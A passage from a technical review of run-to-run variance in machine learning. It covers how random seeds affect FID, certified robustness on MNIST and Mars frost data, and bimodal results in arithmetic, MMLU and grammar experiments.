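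Across all four sizes and 19 stages of training, the relative standard deviation between models ranged from 0.74% to 2.06%, with a median of 1.30%. These 76 settings are not independent, because the 19 stages come from the same runs. At the end of training, the smallest model had the lowest spread, 0.74%, and the second-largest had the highest, 1.72%. Neither larger models nor more training reliably reduced the relative spread.

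Dufour and colleagues suggest that the spread persists because this kind of training adds fresh random noise at every step. That cannot be the whole explanation, because one-pass least squares also receives fresh noise at every step, yet its relative spread shrinks like 1/√d. In the linear theory, a relative spread that does not shrink with size would suggest that the effective dimension does not grow, and a spread of 1.3% would correspond to about 12,000 effective directions at every size. This is only an analogy, and nobody has measured such directions for FID.

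They also changed the sources of randomness one at a time. The standard deviation of FID was 0.34 when only the training noise changed, 0.29 for the initial weights and 0.22 for the data order. With all three fixed, rounding differences between runs on several processors still moved the final weights apart by about 5–6% of their length, but the standard deviation of FID was only 0.047. In some image classifiers, by contrast, changing a single bit of the initial weights produces the full variation in predictions. Jordan reproduced that result but found that it depends on training length. Differences in weights therefore do not imply a particular spread in performance.

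A small spread in FID can mean a large difference in training time when the FID curve is nearly flat. This happened with the largest model, where the luckiest of about 20 seeds needed one million steps to reach the FID that the unluckiest reached after two million.

### Certified robustness

Some statistics vary widely between runs even when accuracy is almost constant. A classifier is certifiably robust on an image if a program can prove that no change of at most ε to each pixel alters the classifier's answer. In *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, Le and Cao (2026) trained ten small networks on MNIST digits and attempted this proof for 100 test images per network.

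Test accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.057 percentage points across networks. At ε = 0.007, the networks were certifiably robust on 54% of the images on average, with a standard deviation of 28.9 percentage points. The difference between these standard deviations is somewhat exaggerated because Le and Cao stopped training each network when its test accuracy reached 99.4%, which keeps the accuracies close together.

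Chance on individual test images cannot explain the spread in robustness between networks. If success on each image were independent, the standard deviation for 100 images would be at most 5 percentage points. Le and Cao also compared each network's results on the first 50 images with its results on the last 50, and the correlation across networks was at least 0.96. Some networks are robust on most images and others on few, so the variation on individual images does not average out as it does for Jordan's classification errors.

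The threshold makes this common difference look larger. Each image has a largest ε at which the proof succeeds, and the score counts how many of these values exceed 0.007. If the values are roughly normally distributed, differences of about 12% between the networks' typical values would be enough to produce the observed spread in the score. Averaging over more images would not remove this spread. Reporting the typical value instead of the score would reduce the exaggeration, but a 12% spread is still far larger than that of a typical pretraining loss.

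On a second dataset, for detecting frost on Mars, the standard deviation was 4.9 to 6.3 points at five of the six values of ε and 11.8 points at the other. Independent successes could produce standard deviations close to the smaller figures. The correlation between halves was as low as 0.31, so choosing the network that did best on one set of images would be much less reliable on this dataset.

### Results with two peaks

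In other tests, runs form separate groups. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small transformers of different sizes, with 200 seeds per size, to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, one group of runs solved most of the 40-digit problems and another solved few.

Such groups can make improvement with model size look sudden. As models grow, the share of successful runs and their average accuracy mostly rise gradually. But a researcher who trains one model per size will see a jump if one run falls in the lower group and the run at the next size falls in the upper group.

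Zhao and colleagues found similar groups in larger language models. They randomly reset the final attention layer and output layer of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with about half a billion weights, and continued training with 80 seeds. The training data mixed news text with multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test of general knowledge. When questions made up 5% of the data, most runs scored close to zero because they did not answer in the required format. At 10%, some runs still failed this way, while others scored at least 25%, the level of random guessing. Above 20%, all runs scored about 25% or higher. A model with three times as many weights consistently reached that level when questions made up 10% of the data.

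Runs of a larger model can still split into two groups. In a test of English grammar, also with 80 seeds, three-layer models formed one group at about 70% accuracy. With six layers, most runs reached 100%, but some scored 0% because they had learned a different rule that also fitted the training examples.

A threshold in the scoring could create such groups artificially, so Zhao and colleagues repeated the analysis with the loss on the test questions. The loss distributions still had two peaks in both the MMLU and grammar experiments, and a statistical test rejected the hypothesis of a single peak. But the distribution of the language models' training losses across 80 seeds had one smooth peak. Runs with small differences in training loss can therefore differ greatly on a particular task, and using a smooth statistic does not guarantee that runs agree.

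The closest parallel in the theory is a non-linear model in which random initial weights lead runs to different solutions. The grammar results fit this well, because the two groups follow different rules. In the other tasks, some low-scoring runs might instead be late, like runs that have not yet escaped a flat point in phase retrieval. Final accuracy cannot distinguish these cases, but training the low-scoring runs for longer would help, since late runs should eventually join the upper group.
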